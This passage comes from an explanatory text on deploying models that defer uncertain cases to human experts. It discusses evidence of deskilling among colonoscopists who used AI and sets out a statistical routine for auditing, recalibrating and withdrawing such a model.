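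Experts may also lose skills they no longer use. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors' rate of finding adenomas, a type of growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in examinations without AI after they had begun using it routinely. A later Norwegian trial did not find such a loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of a system that points out polyps. These are the shares of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

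| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in the earlier study.

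In both studies the doctors still performed every examination. With deferral, they would not see the cases that the model decides, and might lose more skill. The loss could reinforce itself, because a less accurate expert receives fewer cases and so gets less practice. Neither study tested that. Mou and colleagues warn that a system that takes over cases from an expert whose accuracy is falling also reduces human oversight, and recommend that experts always be able to override it.

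### A maintenance routine

The most important check is to label a random sample of the cases the model answered. Suppose the limit on selective risk is 5% and reviewers check 200 answers a month. If the risk is at the limit, they should find about 10 errors. An alarm set at 17 or more errors would then go off by chance in 2.4% of months, or about once every three and a half years. If the true risk had doubled to 10%, as with the new scanner, the alarm would have about a 79% chance of going off in the first month and about a 96% chance of going off within two months. The reviewers need to judge the cases without seeing the model's answer, or they may repeat its mistakes.

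Sending the usual experts some cases on which the model is confident gives them practice and shows whether they have become better than the model on cases they would otherwise no longer receive. The expert is on average 11.4 percentage points less accurate than the updated model, so letting the expert decide a random 50 of 1,000 cases would result in about 6 fewer correct decisions. Recording both the model's and the expert's answers and having a third person settle disagreements would avoid much of that loss.

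A fixed set of labelled cases helps to separate a change in the model from a change in the data. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or settings change, and pausing or returning to the old version if reliability drops. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language model systems, adds a set of fresh cases and measures the share of requests whose type of outcome changes, for example from deferring to answering. Suppose the old version deferred 200 of 1,000 cases, and the new one answers 60 of those but defers 40 that the old one answered. Coverage rises only from 80% to 82%, but the type of outcome changes for 10% of cases, which the developer should inspect. This measure does not detect a changed answer when both versions answer, so the developer must also check accuracy.

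The developer can then use recent audited cases, including some on which the model abstained or deferred, to recalibrate the confidence scores and choose a new cut-off. The developer should test the new cut-off on other cases before relying on it, and refit the rejector if the model or the expert has changed.

The conditions for withdrawing the model should be written down before it goes into use, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse poor results. There should also be a staffing plan, because if the model answers 80% of cases, turning it off gives the experts five times as many cases. After the first alarm, the team running the model might therefore raise the cut-off or stop automatic answers only for the affected scanner, then withdraw the model fully if the next audit also fails.
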